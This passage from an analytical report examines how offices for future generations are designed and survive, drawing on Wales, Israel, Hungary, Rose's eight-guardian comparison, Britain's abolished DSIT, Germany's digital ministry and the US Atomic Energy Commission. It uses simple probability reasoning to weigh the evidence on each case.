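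Academic evidence is less favourable on the duty to involve the public. Research by Anwen Elias of Aberystwyth University found that this part of the Act was especially weak in practice, and that public bodies had made only simple changes, or none, to how they involve people. This finding is useful because it compares what the bodies did before and after the Act. But it concerns the Act as a whole, and does not show whether bodies that worked closely with the commissioner did better than the rest.

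The critics also object to the law's wording. A High Court judge has described the Act as vague and aspirational, and environmental groups told the committee that nobody had used it successfully to challenge a public body's decision. Mick Antoniw, a former legal adviser to the Welsh Government, warned that it could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", the Caerphilly Observer reported. Supporters reply that the Act was never meant to work through the courts. The last Labour government said the lack of enforceable individual rights was deliberate, and several public bodies feared that stricter enforcement would make them concentrate on compliance. That is a reasonable defence of the design, but without court rulings to cite, supporters have to find their evidence in public bodies' decisions.

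Witnesses disagreed about section 20 reviews. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, said it was unclear whether the first two had led to any change. Howe said that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to make a body act. If so, a count of completed reviews understates the power's effect. But threats usually leave little public record, and an office can easily remember only the ones that seemed to work. Dated letters to a body, and its plans from before it received them, would help show whether a threat changed its decision.

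Funding also limits the power. Each review costs extra, and Walker told the committee that new accounting rules prevented the office from saving up for one. The committee wanted ministers to fix this. It also asked the next government to review the whole Act by June 2027 and to consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges. The Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) summarised the committee's view that the Act lacked the power to hold public bodies to account. Plaid Cymru had already promised a review in its manifesto.

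### The call for a pause on AI data centres

In November 2026 Walker asked for a pause on approvals of new AI data centres in Wales until the country had national guidance and safeguards (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). Walker also wanted decisions on data centres to follow the Act. The countryside charity CPRW backed the call in early December (Shipton, 2026, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*). By then the Welsh Government had not announced a pause or, as far as public reports show, replied.

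The outcome is still open, so an observer can decide now what would count as evidence of the commissioner's influence. Planning guidance that required developers to address the Act's goals would be better evidence than a pause on data centres, because it is closer to what the commissioner requested. A pause alone would not be enough, because campaigners could also claim credit for it. Friends of the Earth's *Demand a pause on data centres in Wales* was already collecting signatures in October.

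Economic pressure works against a pause. According to Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales*, the UK government expects a special zone for AI development in South Wales to bring £10 billion of investment and at least 5,000 jobs, some of them temporary. Andy Burnham had already rejected a moratorium at UK level in September, calling data centres a potential "magnet" for investment, according to James (2026), *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*. If Welsh ministers imposed a pause anyway, outside pressure would be a likely cause, and the commissioner would be one possible source of it.

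Section 20 does not require ministers to answer a public call like this one, but they will have to respond to any recommendations from Walker's energy review. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, so that review could get the commissioner a formal answer to at least part of the question.

### How to trace an office's influence

The best evidence that an office changed a decision is something that would probably not exist if the office had made no difference. A minister's mention of future generations in a speech is weak evidence, because the law encourages such language. Suppose ministers mention them in 90% of cases where the office had influence and in 70% of cases where it had none. An observer who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the office changed the decision should raise that estimate only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%, after hearing the speech.

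Suppose instead that the observer finds that a clause in the office's own words entered the draft policy a week after the office gave advice. If that happens in 40% of cases where the office had influence and 5% of cases where it did not, the observer's belief in influence should rise to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.05), or about 89%. The percentages are illustrative, but the speech is weak evidence on any plausible figures.

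An outsider can apply the same reasoning to any office in seven steps:

1. Choose the decisions before looking at the results. Take every major recommendation from one year, or a random sample, and include those that the government refused.
2. Find out what the government planned before the office intervened. Use dated drafts, budgets, manifestos and votes.
3. Write down exactly what the office asked for and when, and who else had already asked for it.
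4. Check whether the decision was still open when the advice arrived. Look for private meetings as well as public statements.
5. Look for something in the final decision that only the office had proposed, such as a condition, a figure or a form of words.
6. Interview people who had no reason to flatter the office, especially officials who wanted a different outcome. Where possible, compare the decision with a similar one that the office left alone.
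7. Record whether the office changed the outcome, changed only its terms or timing, or had no visible effect, and how confident the evidence allows you to be. Check again after the next change of government, because a later minister may reverse the decision.

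## Deciding how much power to give it: Israel, Hungary and the other guardians

The Welsh commissioner can investigate and criticise but cannot stop a decision. Two older guardians had more power. Israel's could delay a bill in parliament, and Hungary's could go to court to protect the environment. Neither lasted more than about five years in its original form. Several scholars have concluded that giving a guardian real power provokes politicians into closing it, so founders should ask for less power. They may be right, but their advice rests on very few cases.

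### Israel: the power to make parliament wait

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created its Commissioner for Future Generations in 2001. Jones and colleagues report that a special Knesset committee chose the commissioner, whom the Speaker then appointed for a five-year term. Anyone who had been active in politics in the previous two years was ineligible. The first and only commissioner was Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge. The remit covered 12 areas, including health, natural resources, technology and the economy.

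The commissioner's strongest power was to delay bills. The commissioner could examine any bill that might harm future generations, speak before the committee handling it, and ask for enough time to prepare an opinion. Members could then ignore the opinion and pass the bill, so this delaying veto was most effective when the government was in a hurry. Suppose the government had to pass its budget by the end of December, and in the middle of the month the commissioner asked for three weeks to study a cut in school spending. The committee could drop the cut from the budget, negotiate with the commissioner or miss the deadline. Of the eight guardians that Rose compares, only Israel's had any part in the stage at which parliament adopts a law.

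The office had four employees, or one for every three policy areas, so it could not have studied most bills in depth. Its power to delay bills probably made up for some of this, because committee chairs who wanted to avoid a delay had a reason to consult the office early.

When the commissioner's term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not appoint a successor, although public support for the office had grown since 2001. Jones and colleagues give the budget as the apparent reason. Rose, drawing on Israeli research, reports conflicts over the budget and over the commissioner's strong influence on parliamentary work. Four salaries are a tiny item in a national budget, so saving money was probably not the main motive.

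Two features of the design made closure easy. The Knesset controlled the budget of an office that could delay the Knesset's own bills. The office also needed a new appointment every five years, so its opponents could close it by not appointing anyone, without having to repeal a law or defend a vote against future generations. The founders could have kept the office's power to delay bills and still made closure harder, for example by letting a commissioner stay in the post until a successor took over.

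### Hungary: the power to go to court

Hungary's Ombudsman for Future Generations, created in 2008, had a narrower remit than the Israeli commissioner but far more staff and more ways to intervene. Its main task was to protect the right to a healthy environment, which was then in the constitution. Rose counts 34 employees, most of them lawyers and the rest natural and social scientists. Parliament elected the ombudsman, who had to be a lawyer with expertise in environmental or conservation law and could not have held political office or belonged to a party in the previous four years.

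Much of the work began with complaints from citizens. Staff investigated, and if an activity was damaging the environment, the ombudsman could demand that it stop, backed by the police and other enforcement bodies, or take the matter to court. Jones and colleagues put the caseload at over 200 substantive cases a year, many of them successful. That is about six for each employee. The office also commented on bills and researched long-term development.

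Jones and colleagues suspect that individual complaints took up too much of the office's effort. This is a weakness in a guardian of the future, because people complain about problems near them now, such as a neighboring quarry, and those not yet born can't complain. An office with a right to sue needs time and money for cases it chooses itself, or complainants will set its priorities.

In 2010 the right-wing party Fidesz won a two-thirds majority in parliament, enough to replace the constitution. Parliament adopted a new one in April 2011, effective January 2012, as Krajnyák writes in *Hungary*. A single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights replaced four commissioners, and the ombudsman for future generations became one of the new commissioner's deputies. The post lost almost half of its instruments, and its budget had large cuts. Since then the deputy has needed the commissioner's help to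 reach the government.

Jones and colleagues think the ombudsman's interventions against government and private interests probably created pressure to weaken the office. But the merger also covered commissioners for other subjects. Fidesz may have wanted fewer independent critics of any kind, in which case a weaker ombudsman for future generations might have been merged too.

The deputy's post outlasted the Fidesz government, and Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights Ombudsman*, credits the Hungarian model with influencing environmental protection in the country. But the deputy's formal position is weak. The Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights says on its website that nobody has to respond to the proposals in a deputy's policy statements. The deputy also depends on the commissioner for staff and money, so a passive commissioner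 can leave an active deputy short of both. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights group, describes the commissioner's office as part of a general failure to protect human rights in Hungary. The international alliance that accredits such institutions had downgraded the office to "B" status over its independence and performance.

Gyula Bándi, the current deputy, won a second six-year term in December 2022 with 163 votes in a parliament of 199 members, according to *Dr. Gyula Bándi re-elected as Deputy-Commissioner for Future Generations*. The governing parties had 135 seats, so part of the opposition must have supported Bándi. The deputy was still producing work in 2025, such as a public statement on urban soils for World Soil Day. This work is useful but falls far short of handling 200 cases a year.

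The next change of government came in April 2026, when the Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats and ended 16 years of Fidesz rule (Wahl, *Hungary*, 2026). This gave Tisza the two-thirds majority it needs to amend or replace the constitution (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*). In July parliament passed a seventeenth amendment to the constitution (2026) that promised an entirely new one after broad consultation. The amendment also removed the president of the republic from office the day after it took effect. Bándi's term runs until December 2028, but the president's removal shows that a fixed term gives little protection against a majority that large. The new constitution could restore the ombudsman's old powers, keep the deputy or abolish the post.

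### Eight guardians compared

Rose built an index to compare guardians across countries, scoring their formal capacity out of 21. A guardian earns points for each type of instrument it can use, each stage of policymaking it can reach and each branch of government it has access to, and for the strength of its legal basis.

| Guardian | Years | Score out of 21 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary's ombudsman | 2008–2011 | 19 | Downgraded |
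| Israel's commissioner | 2001–2006 | 15 | Post left empty |
| Hungary's deputy commissioner | Since 2012 | 13 | Still active |
| Wales's commissioner | Since 2016 | 12 | Still active |
| Canada's environment commissioner | Since 1996 | Middling | Still active |
| Malta's guardian | Since 2012 | Low | Still active |
| UK Sustainable Development Commission | 2000–2011 | Low, same as Malta | Closed |
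| France's council | 1993–1995 | 6 | Posts left empty |

Four of the eight guardians closed, including the two strongest and the weakest, all around the time of a change of government. Rose concludes that guardians survive best when they have moderate power and a firm legal basis, and when they and politicians depend on each other.

The index is a rough measure, as Rose acknowledges. It gives no extra weight to the more powerful instruments, so a right to sue counts for no more than public outreach. It also leaves out staff and money. Britain's commission, with 60 employees, scored near the bottom, while Israel's commissioner, with four, came second.

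Chance could easily explain why strong guardians did badly. Rose calls a guardian strong if it rests on a law passed by parliament and has at least one hard power. Three qualify, in Hungary, Israel and Wales, and two of them closed. Overall, four of the eight guardians closed. If those four were picked at random, there would be 70 possible combinations, of which 30 include exactly two of the strong guardians and 5 include all three. At least two strong guardians would therefore close half the time.

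That test ignores how long each guardian had been open. The closed ones lasted 5.5 years on average, and the open ones had reached an average of 15 years by December 2023. Together that is four closures in 82 agency-years, or 4.9 per 100. The American agencies in the survival studies closed at a rate of nearly 4 per 100 and the British bodies at 7.4, so guardians as a group seem no more fragile than ordinary public bodies. The three strong guardians account for about 17 of the 82 years but half of the closures. If every year had carried the same risk, there would have been about a one-in-five chance of at least two of the four closures falling on strong guardians. This result is a little more worrying than the first test's, but a founder should not give up an important power because of it.

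The finding about middling power seems better supported, but scholars had predicted only part of it. If four of the eight guardians had closed at random, the chance that they would include the two strongest and the weakest is 5 in 70, or about 7%. Scholars had predicted that strong guardians would close, but nobody had predicted the closures at the weak end, and in a group of eight it is easy to find some pattern afterwards.

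The link with changes of government is harder to explain by chance. Hungary's downgrade was the slowest of the four, taking effect about 20 months after the election. If governments changed every four years, the 20 months after each change would make up about 42% of the time, and the chance of all four closures falling within those months would be 0.42⁴, or about 3%. The calculation is crude, but the result agrees with Lewis's much larger American study.

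### The survivors had not faced the same test

A guardian's survival is weak evidence of its durability if nothing has threatened it. When Rose made the comparison, Fidesz had governed Hungary for as long as the deputy's office had existed, and Labour had led every Welsh government since 1999. The two highest-scoring survivors had therefore never faced a change of governing party. Both faced their first in the spring of 2026.

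Canada's commissioner had outlasted two changes of governing party, in 2006 and 2015. No other guardian with middling power had outlasted one. The commissioner is part of the Auditor General's office, which examines how the government spends public money. A government would have to attack its own auditor to get rid of the commissioner, so being part of that office may explain the commissioner's survival better than its power score does. Malta's guardian also outlasted a change of governing party, in 2013, but its formal power is low.

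The average of 15 years also depends heavily on Canada. Without it, the survivors averaged only about 11 years by the end of 2023, and Britain's commission had lasted ten before it closed. A researcher doing the same study in 2009 would have counted the British commission as a survivor and Hungary's ombudsman as a promising new one.

Members of a weak guardian can use resignation as a threat only if ministers would be embarrassed to lose them. The Maltese guardian survived, but in its early years it had so little money that its members stepped down. The government responded by giving it a larger budget and more staff. When the French council's president, the oceanographer Jacques Cousteau, resigned in protest at the decision to conduct nuclear weapons tests, the French government left the council's posts empty.

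### Will a short-sighted government create a strong guardian?

Kates's bootstrap objection says that it will not. The argument has four premises:

1. Elected politicians neglect the future because of the pressures they work under.
2. A strong guardian would make it harder for them to give in to those pressures.
3. Only those politicians can create the guardian.
4. Politicians do not create bodies that would stop them from doing what they are under pressure to do.

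No strong guardian will therefore appear until the pressures have eased, and by then the country will have less need of one. The philosopher Karsten Klint Jensen makes a similar argument and calls it a Münchhausen problem, after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

The Hungarian and Israeli guardians are counter-examples to the argument, and its fourth premise is false. People sometimes restrict their own future choices because they know their weaknesses. Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens, and Rose cites research on governments that hand over some decisions for the same reason. The Knesset gave reasons of this kind for wanting a commissioner.

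Politicians may also create strong guardians out of self-interest. The founders get the credit at once, while the delays and lawsuits come later and mostly affect other people. That should appeal to a short-sighted politician. If so, democratic short-sightedness can help create a strong guardian, though it gives the founders no reason to protect it.

Kates allows one solution: changing politicians' incentives first, for example by abolishing the filibuster, the US Senate practice that lets a minority block most bills. Rose's cases suggest that a founder need not wait for such a large change. Wales met four of five conditions that might make a strong guardian easier to create, such as low unemployment and few governing parties, while Israel met none. However, these conditions are only indirect measures of short-sightedness.

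### Will the next government abolish it?

Rose calls the opposite worry the inverted bootstrap objection. It also needs four premises:

1. A strong guardian will sooner or later obstruct something that the elected majority wants.
2. The majority will consider the obstruction illegitimate, or at least too costly.
3. The majority has the means to close or weaken the guardian.
4. It will use them rather than put up with the guardian.

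The obvious counter-example, Wales, is not a very good one. Its commissioner is the weakest of the three strong guardians and counts as strong because public bodies cannot simply ignore its recommendations. The commissioner opposed the government's motorway and kept the office, but the First Minister then cancelled the motorway, so the government never had to choose between the motorway and the office.

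The third premise depends on the law. In Israel a majority could close the office without voting on it. In Hungary closing the office required two-thirds of parliament, which would have been enough protection in most years but was not in 2010.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Central banks and constitutional courts regularly frustrate elected governments, yet most have lasted for decades. They have defenders whom governments fear. For example, investors may demand higher interest rates from a government that takes control of its central bank. They don't react this way when a government closes a guardian for future generations. Power may therefore endanger an office mainly when the office lacks allies.

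The inverted objection also fails to explain why governments closed weak guardians such as the French council and the British commission, which could not block anything. A simpler explanation fits both ends of Rose's ranking: a government closes a guardian when keeping it is more trouble than closing it. Strong guardians cause a great deal of trouble, and weak ones are very easy to close even though they cause little. All four surviving guardians rest on an act of parliament, which neither the French nor the British one did.

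Eight cases cannot confirm that an office's survival depends on how much trouble it causes compared with how much trouble it would be to close. But if this account is right, a founder does not have to give up the delaying veto, as they would if power itself were fatal. They can keep it and make the office harder to close through the law, through people who rely on the office's work, and through a budget that its opponents do not control alone.

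### The democratic objection

Some critics think that a strong guardian should be closed. Voters cannot remove a commissioner who gets a decision wrong, as they can a minister. The people whom the commissioner represents cannot do so either, because they do not exist yet, and nobody can check what they would want. One guardian may decide that future generations need a nuclear power station, and the next may oppose it on their behalf. On this view, a guardian's claim to speak for the future gives extra authority to what is only one official's opinion.

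Part of the answer depends on the power in question, because guardians' powers differ in how much they take away from elected politicians.

| Power | What an elected majority must do to get its way | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing | France's council |
| Duty to respond | Give its reasons in public | Wales's commissioner |
| Delaying veto | Wait | Israel's commissioner |
| Right to sue | Win in court, or change the law | Hungary's ombudsman |

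None of these powers lets a guardian make the final decision against a determined majority. A duty to respond arguably improves democracy, since voters learn why ministers rejected the advice. A delay is harder to defend, because near an election or a budget deadline it can kill a bill. Limiting the delay to, say, 60 days and allowing only one per bill would address most of that concern. A right to sue is easier to defend when the guardian enforces a right that parliament has already written into law, as in Hungary, because a court then decides whether the guardian is correct.

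Defenders also reply that an elected majority is not fully representative either. If people should have a say in decisions that affect them, then leaving out future people is a democratic failing, which a guardian partly corrects. This is a good argument for giving future people some kind of voice, but it does not show that a particular commissioner is the right person to speak for them.

To close that gap, the political scientist Graham Smith suggests in a 2020 article on the legitimacy of offices for future generations that they build deliberative mini-publics into their work. These are panels of ordinary citizens, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. A guardian could ask such a panel which three or four issues to pursue each year, or whether a particular bill was worth delaying. A minister who then rejected the guardian's position would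 also be rejecting the considered view of a cross-section of voters.

Panel members are alive today and, like other voters, may favour their own interests. But they do not face re-election, and MacKenzie's argument that such panels can take a longer view applies here too. It is less clear that participation would keep an office open. Hungary's ombudsman dealt with citizens every day and had support from campaign groups, but Rose observes that this did not guarantee the office's survival. Most people who make a complaint never learn what else the office does. A panel that meets repeatedly, and whose members tell others about it, might create firmer support, but no guardian has tested this for long enough to tell.

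Other scholars propose that voters approve a guardian by referendum and place it in the constitution. This would answer the objection that nobody voted for the office, although a referendum held in 2030 is weak evidence of what voters want in 2050.

### Newer bodies with softer powers

The Welsh commissioner is the most recent of Rose's eight guardians. Newer initiatives have mostly relied on persuasion, as one would expect if their founders had learned from Israel and Hungary, and as Kates would have predicted.

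The European Commission, which proposes and enforces European Union law, made one of its members responsible for intergenerational fairness in December 2024. Glenn Micallef of Malta combines this with youth, culture and sport. He is a politician inside the executive, not an independent guardian, and he cannot veto colleagues' proposals. But unlike most guardians, he can object to proposed laws before they become public, because the Commission drafts them. In autumn 2025 the Commission also asked about 150 randomly selected citizens to advise on its strategy for intergenerational fairness, an approach close to Smith's. The portfolio exists only because the Commission's president created it, so the next president can drop it in 2029 without having to abolish an office.

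The United Nations has gone less far. In September 2024 its member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which is not legally binding. Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed a special envoy for future generations, but member states only took note of the idea in the declaration. They also agreed that the General Assembly would review progress at the session that begins in September 2028. A review date is useful, but without a staffed office somebody else has to collect the evidence for the review.

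Two older bodies show that an office with soft powers can last. Scotland's Futures Forum, a think tank attached to the Scottish Parliament, has carried out research and education since 2005 and outlasted the change of governing party in 2007. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures opened in the Prime Minister's Office in 2009. It trains civil servants to plan for unlikely but severe events and cannot intervene in legislation. Jones and colleagues consider it broadly successful but doubt that Britain could copy it, partly because the same party has governed Singapore for half a century. The Centre, like the Hungarian and Welsh guardians before 2026, has never had to win over a new governing party.

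Scotland has also debated a stronger body. In 2025 Sarah Boyack, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced a bill to create a future generations commissioner. Scotland already had several commissioners, campaigners wanted more, and in 2024 the parliament's finance committee had called for a halt to new ones while it reviewed their cost and purpose. Neither bootstrap objection covers this obstacle to the bill. Offering to weaken the new commissioner's powers would not have addressed the committee's concern, because even a weak commissioner needs an office and staff.

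## Deciding where it sits: technology ministries and their alternatives

Where an office sits in government affects its budget, its access to ministers and its distance from politics, regardless of its legal powers. A founder has four main locations to choose from.

| Location | What it gives | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry of its own | A budget and a cabinet seat | A new prime minister breaks it up |
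| A unit beside the head of government | Access and borrowed authority | The leader leaves or loses interest |
| A unit inside an existing department | Staff, money and the weight of a senior minister | The department's main business crowds it out |
| An independent body | Distance from politics | Ministers ignore it or cut its budget |

A cabinet seat matters because ministers settle disputes over money and legislation in cabinet. In Britain a ministry usually also has a parliamentary committee that follows its work. When the government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in July 2026, its committee's official remit shrank to one body, the Government Office for Science, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026).

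But a minister has no natural authority over other ministers. Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham’s approach* argues that an ordinary department can never direct its peers, so anything that affects the whole of government has to be run from the centre. It argues that the department Britain created to manage its exit from the European Union struggled for this reason. The Institute for Government had recommended a stronger centre in 2024, and Thomas, in *Burnham is right to create an Office of the Prime Minister*, welcomed Prime Minister Andy Burnham's decision to build one.

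A unit at the centre of government depends on its sponsor. Edward Heath set up the Central Policy Review Staff, a small think tank in the Cabinet Office, in 1971 to take a longer view across departments. It survived changes of governing party in 1974 and 1979, but Margaret Thatcher closed it in 1983, after a leaked paper on cutting the welfare state embarrassed the government.

The Government Digital Service, which modernises public services online, also began in the Cabinet Office, in 2011. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, credits its early success to the Cabinet Office's power to force reluctant departments to cooperate. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, recalls that the service struggled to change government from there. Both accounts can be right, because the early successes came under Francis Maude,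 a minister who cared about the subject and could block other departments' IT spending, and he left the post in 2015.

A unit inside a large department can do well if it helps with the department's main work. Science and research sat in Britain's business department from 2009 to 2023, and Hillman (2026), in *DSIT's demise need not be a disaster*, calls this "a pretty happy" precedent because a big department has more influence in cabinet. University teaching fared worse in the education department, which gives it a lower priority than schools and early years. In most departments, an office for catastrophic risk would probably be treated more like university teaching, since its work would seldom help a minister meet this year's targets.

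### Britain's Ministry of Technology

Harold Wilson's Labour government created the Ministry of Technology in October 1964 to bring advanced technology into British industry. Its first minister, Frank Cousins, led a large trade union. The ministry took over government research laboratories, then absorbed the Ministry of Aviation in 1967 and the Ministry of Power in 1969. By then it was responsible for buying military aircraft and for the coal, gas and electricity industries.

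This growth brought money and staff but made the ministry harder to distinguish from an ordinary industry department. By 1970 there was little reason to keep industry and trade apart. After winning the June election that year, the Conservatives merged most of the ministry with the Board of Trade in October to form the Department of Trade and Industry. A separate ministry took over aircraft supply, and most of the work continued. A founder who wants a ministry to keep its distinct purpose should therefore be wary of offers to enlarge it.

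### The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023 to represent science and technology separately in cabinet. The Chinese news site Huxiu put the department's research and development budget for 2025–26 at £13.9 billion, more than three times what the business department spent in a year (虎嗅网, 2026, *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议*). DSIT also secured £86 billion for public research from 2026 to 2030, a British record.

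Its influence over other departments was weaker than you would expect from its budget. Dunlop, who thinks the department made sense, concedes that it struggled at first to influence the rest of government. Ball quotes Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, who listed low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress in important policy areas.

Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and dissolved DSIT the next day. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and digital services, telecoms and online safety went to the culture department. Responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, along with the AI Security Institute, as its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out. A new AI taskforce works beside the prime minister, and the AI minister attends cabinet without being a full member. MLex's *UK govt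 details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reported that more than seven weeks after the abolition, the government had still not settled which departments would take a few policy areas.

The government argued that technology underpins every industry and public service, so responsibility for it belongs where it can have the most direct effect. That is reasonable for a mature technology that each department can manage on its own, but less convincing for AI, because one model can affect hospitals, banks and military planning at once. The AI minister now works across two departments, neither of which runs the Government Digital Service. Dunlop expects coordination to become harder.

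DSIT's closure also shows that allies can't always keep an office open. The trade body techUK and the Startup Coalition published an open letter defending it before the decision was final, The Stack (2026) reported, and the president of the Royal Society warned against making science a secondary concern. But the Russell Group of leading universities accepted the new arrangement. Allies protect an office best when nobody else can give them what it provides, but most of these organisations depended on the research budget and on having an official to call, and another department could provide both.

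Labour inherited DSIT from the Conservatives in 2024, kept it and moved the Government Digital Service into it. A new prime minister, also from Labour, then broke it up. This fits the finding by James and colleagues that ministers tended to close their predecessors' creations.

### What reorganisation costs

Creating a new British department directly costs at least £15 million, and lost productivity can add as much as £34 million, according to the Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments*. The Department for Work and Pensions cost around £170 million to create, mainly because its employees received a more generous pay settlement, but the institute treats that case as an outlier.

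These sums are small for DSIT. Even the full £49 million would be about 0.35% of its research budget for one year. The loss of working time is more serious. The institute estimates that a fifth of staff become 20% less productive for ten months or more, according to Civil Service World. Across a whole department, that is 4% of output for ten months, or about 3.3% of a year's work.

A small office would lose a larger share, because a move usually changes everybody's manager, computer system and building at once. If all 50 people in an office lost 20% of their productivity for ten months, the office would lose more than eight years of one person's work. If the reorganisation affected only a fifth of them, it would lose about 1.7 years.

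New departments also take a long time to settle. The business and energy department that Britain created in 2016 took two years to start working normally, Huxiu reports. If DSIT took as long, it worked normally for only about 17 of its 41 months. The true figure may be lower, because the arrival of the Government Digital Service in 2024 caused further delays, according to a parliamentary science committee report cited in Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*.

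When departments merge, specialists may leave and not come back. Britain's 2020 merger of its foreign and overseas aid departments cost at least £24.7 million, and turnover in one senior grade nearly doubled. A department can recruit more diplomats, but an office that tests advanced technology may depend on a few people whom private companies would gladly hire.

Reorganisation can still be worthwhile. The Institute for Government accepts that it can force a neglected issue onto the agenda or shake up a failing department. A founder proposing a new ministry should be able to explain why giving an existing office a stronger mandate would not achieve the same thing without the lost year.

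### Germany's digital ministry

Germany created the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation in May 2025 under Karsten Wildberger, a former chief executive in electronics retail. The ministry manages about €4.47 billion for 2026, according to heise online's *Bundestag Approves 4.47 Billion Euros for Digital Ministry in 2026*. Nearly €2.3 billion of this is for broadband.

Only €1.36 billion comes from the ministry's own section of the federal budget. The other €3.11 billion comes from a temporary fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality, and *Der Digitalhaushalt 2026* (Bertschek, Breithaupt and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has settled how to pay for the work when the fund ends. The parliamentary budget committee approved €1.52 billion for the ministry's own section in 2027, an increase of about 12% (Bundestag, *Haushalt 2027*, 2026).

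Unlike DSIT, the ministry also has a veto over other ministries' IT projects, which need its approval if they cost more than €500,000 in a year or €3 million in total, or have strategic importance. Previously only the finance ministry had such a veto, according to heise online's *Approval Requirement*. The digital ministry cannot award a contract for an alternative to a project it refuses, because German ministers are responsible for their own departments.

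This partly answers the claim that no department can direct its peers, because a ministry can block others if the head of government lends it the authority, as the chancellor did here by decree. But the veto has exemptions for security and police work, and it does not apply to the defence ministry, where digital spending is growing fastest. Defence has just become the largest category of digital spending in the core federal budget, and Bertschek and colleagues find that such spending in that budget would have stagnated without defence.

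Bundesrechnungshof's *Verwaltungsdigitalisierung* (2026), an audit from July 2026, reports other weaknesses. The ministry could not check all the projects subject to its veto before the budget deadlines, and no rule determined what would happen if another ministry ignored the conditions it set. The ministry replied that it had never planned to check everything in time and could attach conditions later, but the auditors doubted that late conditions would be lawful or effective. In November the government described the veto as fully in use since work on the 2027 budget began, according to Bundestag's *Bundesregierung setzt auf zentrale IT-Steuerung* (2026). This does not answer the auditors' criticism, because the ministry could use its veto widely and still check only some of the projects closely.

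At the end of 2026, the ministry is open, has a growing budget and has not yet faced a change of government. It is a better test of whether a new ministry can control spending than of whether it can guard against long-term risks, because it spends most of its money on networks, software and online public services.

### A minister for the future

Sweden tried a cabinet seat without a department. In October 2014 Prime Minister Stefan Löfven appointed Kristina Persson minister for strategic development and Nordic cooperation, a post widely known as minister for the future. She had a small staff in the Prime Minister's Office and set up groups to study the future of work, the green transition and global cooperation.

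The post gave Persson access to colleagues but no budget large enough to interest them and no law they had to follow. His groups may have influenced some colleagues' thinking, but ministers could easily carry on as before. Löfven removed him in a reshuffle in May 2016 and did not appoint another minister for the future, though Löfven remained prime minister until 2021. Ending the post required no vote and disrupted almost nothing.

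Even without electoral turnover, the United Arab Emirates moved its future portfolio after four years, but the move did not threaten the policy because the same leaders remained in charge. They had added "the Future" to the name of the cabinet affairs ministry in 2016 and appointed a minister of state for AI in 2017. In 2020, according to Emerging Europe, they appointed a minister of state for government development and the future to prepare the country for the next 50 years.

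The Emirati posts are weak evidence of how similar posts would fare in a democracy because, like Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, they have never faced a hostile successor government. The Emirates also have no opposition parties and little independent journalism, so it is hard to check whether the ministers affect government decisions. At most, the case suggests that a long-term portfolio is easier to keep when its sponsor stays in power, which an elected government cannot guarantee.

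### When a ministry promotes what it should restrain

A ministry for a new technology usually has the job of helping that technology grow, which is a problem if the ministry must also restrain it. Companies that benefit from the ministry's programmes lobby for its budget, and the minister comes to rely on the industry's growth as the main evidence of success. A safety rule that slows the industry then damages the minister's record and angers the ministry's best allies. Even honest officials can end up deciding every doubtful case in favour of going ahead.

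Suppose that delaying a new reactor for a year would cost the public £10 million in lost electricity and remove a 2% chance of an accident costing £1 billion. The delay would avoid £20 million in accident costs on average, so it is worthwhile. But a ministry that has promised more nuclear power would also lose support and prestige, so it may treat the delay as if it cost £30 million and let the reactor start.

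A regulator with no stake in the electricity supply would get this case right. But it might also delay the reactor to remove a 0.1% chance of the same accident, which would cost the public £10 million for a benefit worth £1 million. Separating promotion from regulation replaces one bias with a risk of the opposite one. The better arrangement depends on which error would do more harm, and when a catastrophe would be irreversible, too much caution is usually less harmful than too little.

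The US Atomic Energy Commission is the classic example of combining the two roles. A 1954 law required it both to encourage a private nuclear power industry and to protect the public from that industry's dangers. The powerful congressional committee that oversaw it, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, also championed nuclear power.

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published an estimate that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. Reactors then became much larger, and a new study in 1964 and 1965 produced estimates as high as 45,000 deaths. The commission did not release this work until 1973. The new study assumed a total failure of safety systems and gave no probability, so the commission's defenders could say the figure might have misled the public. But the commission had published the smaller 1957 figure despite similar limitations.

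The commission's promotion of nuclear power also affected its safety research. The division that was developing a new type of reactor controlled much of the safety research on existing ones, and it gave the new reactor priority. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts testified that they doubted the evidence for its rules on emergency cooling. In 1973 the commission moved safety research out of the division, but by then its critics wanted a complete separation.

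Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in October 1974. From January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected reactors, while a new energy research administration took over promotion, most of the laboratories and the nuclear weapons programme. The new regulator kept the old regulatory staff, so attitudes did not change at once. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulator.

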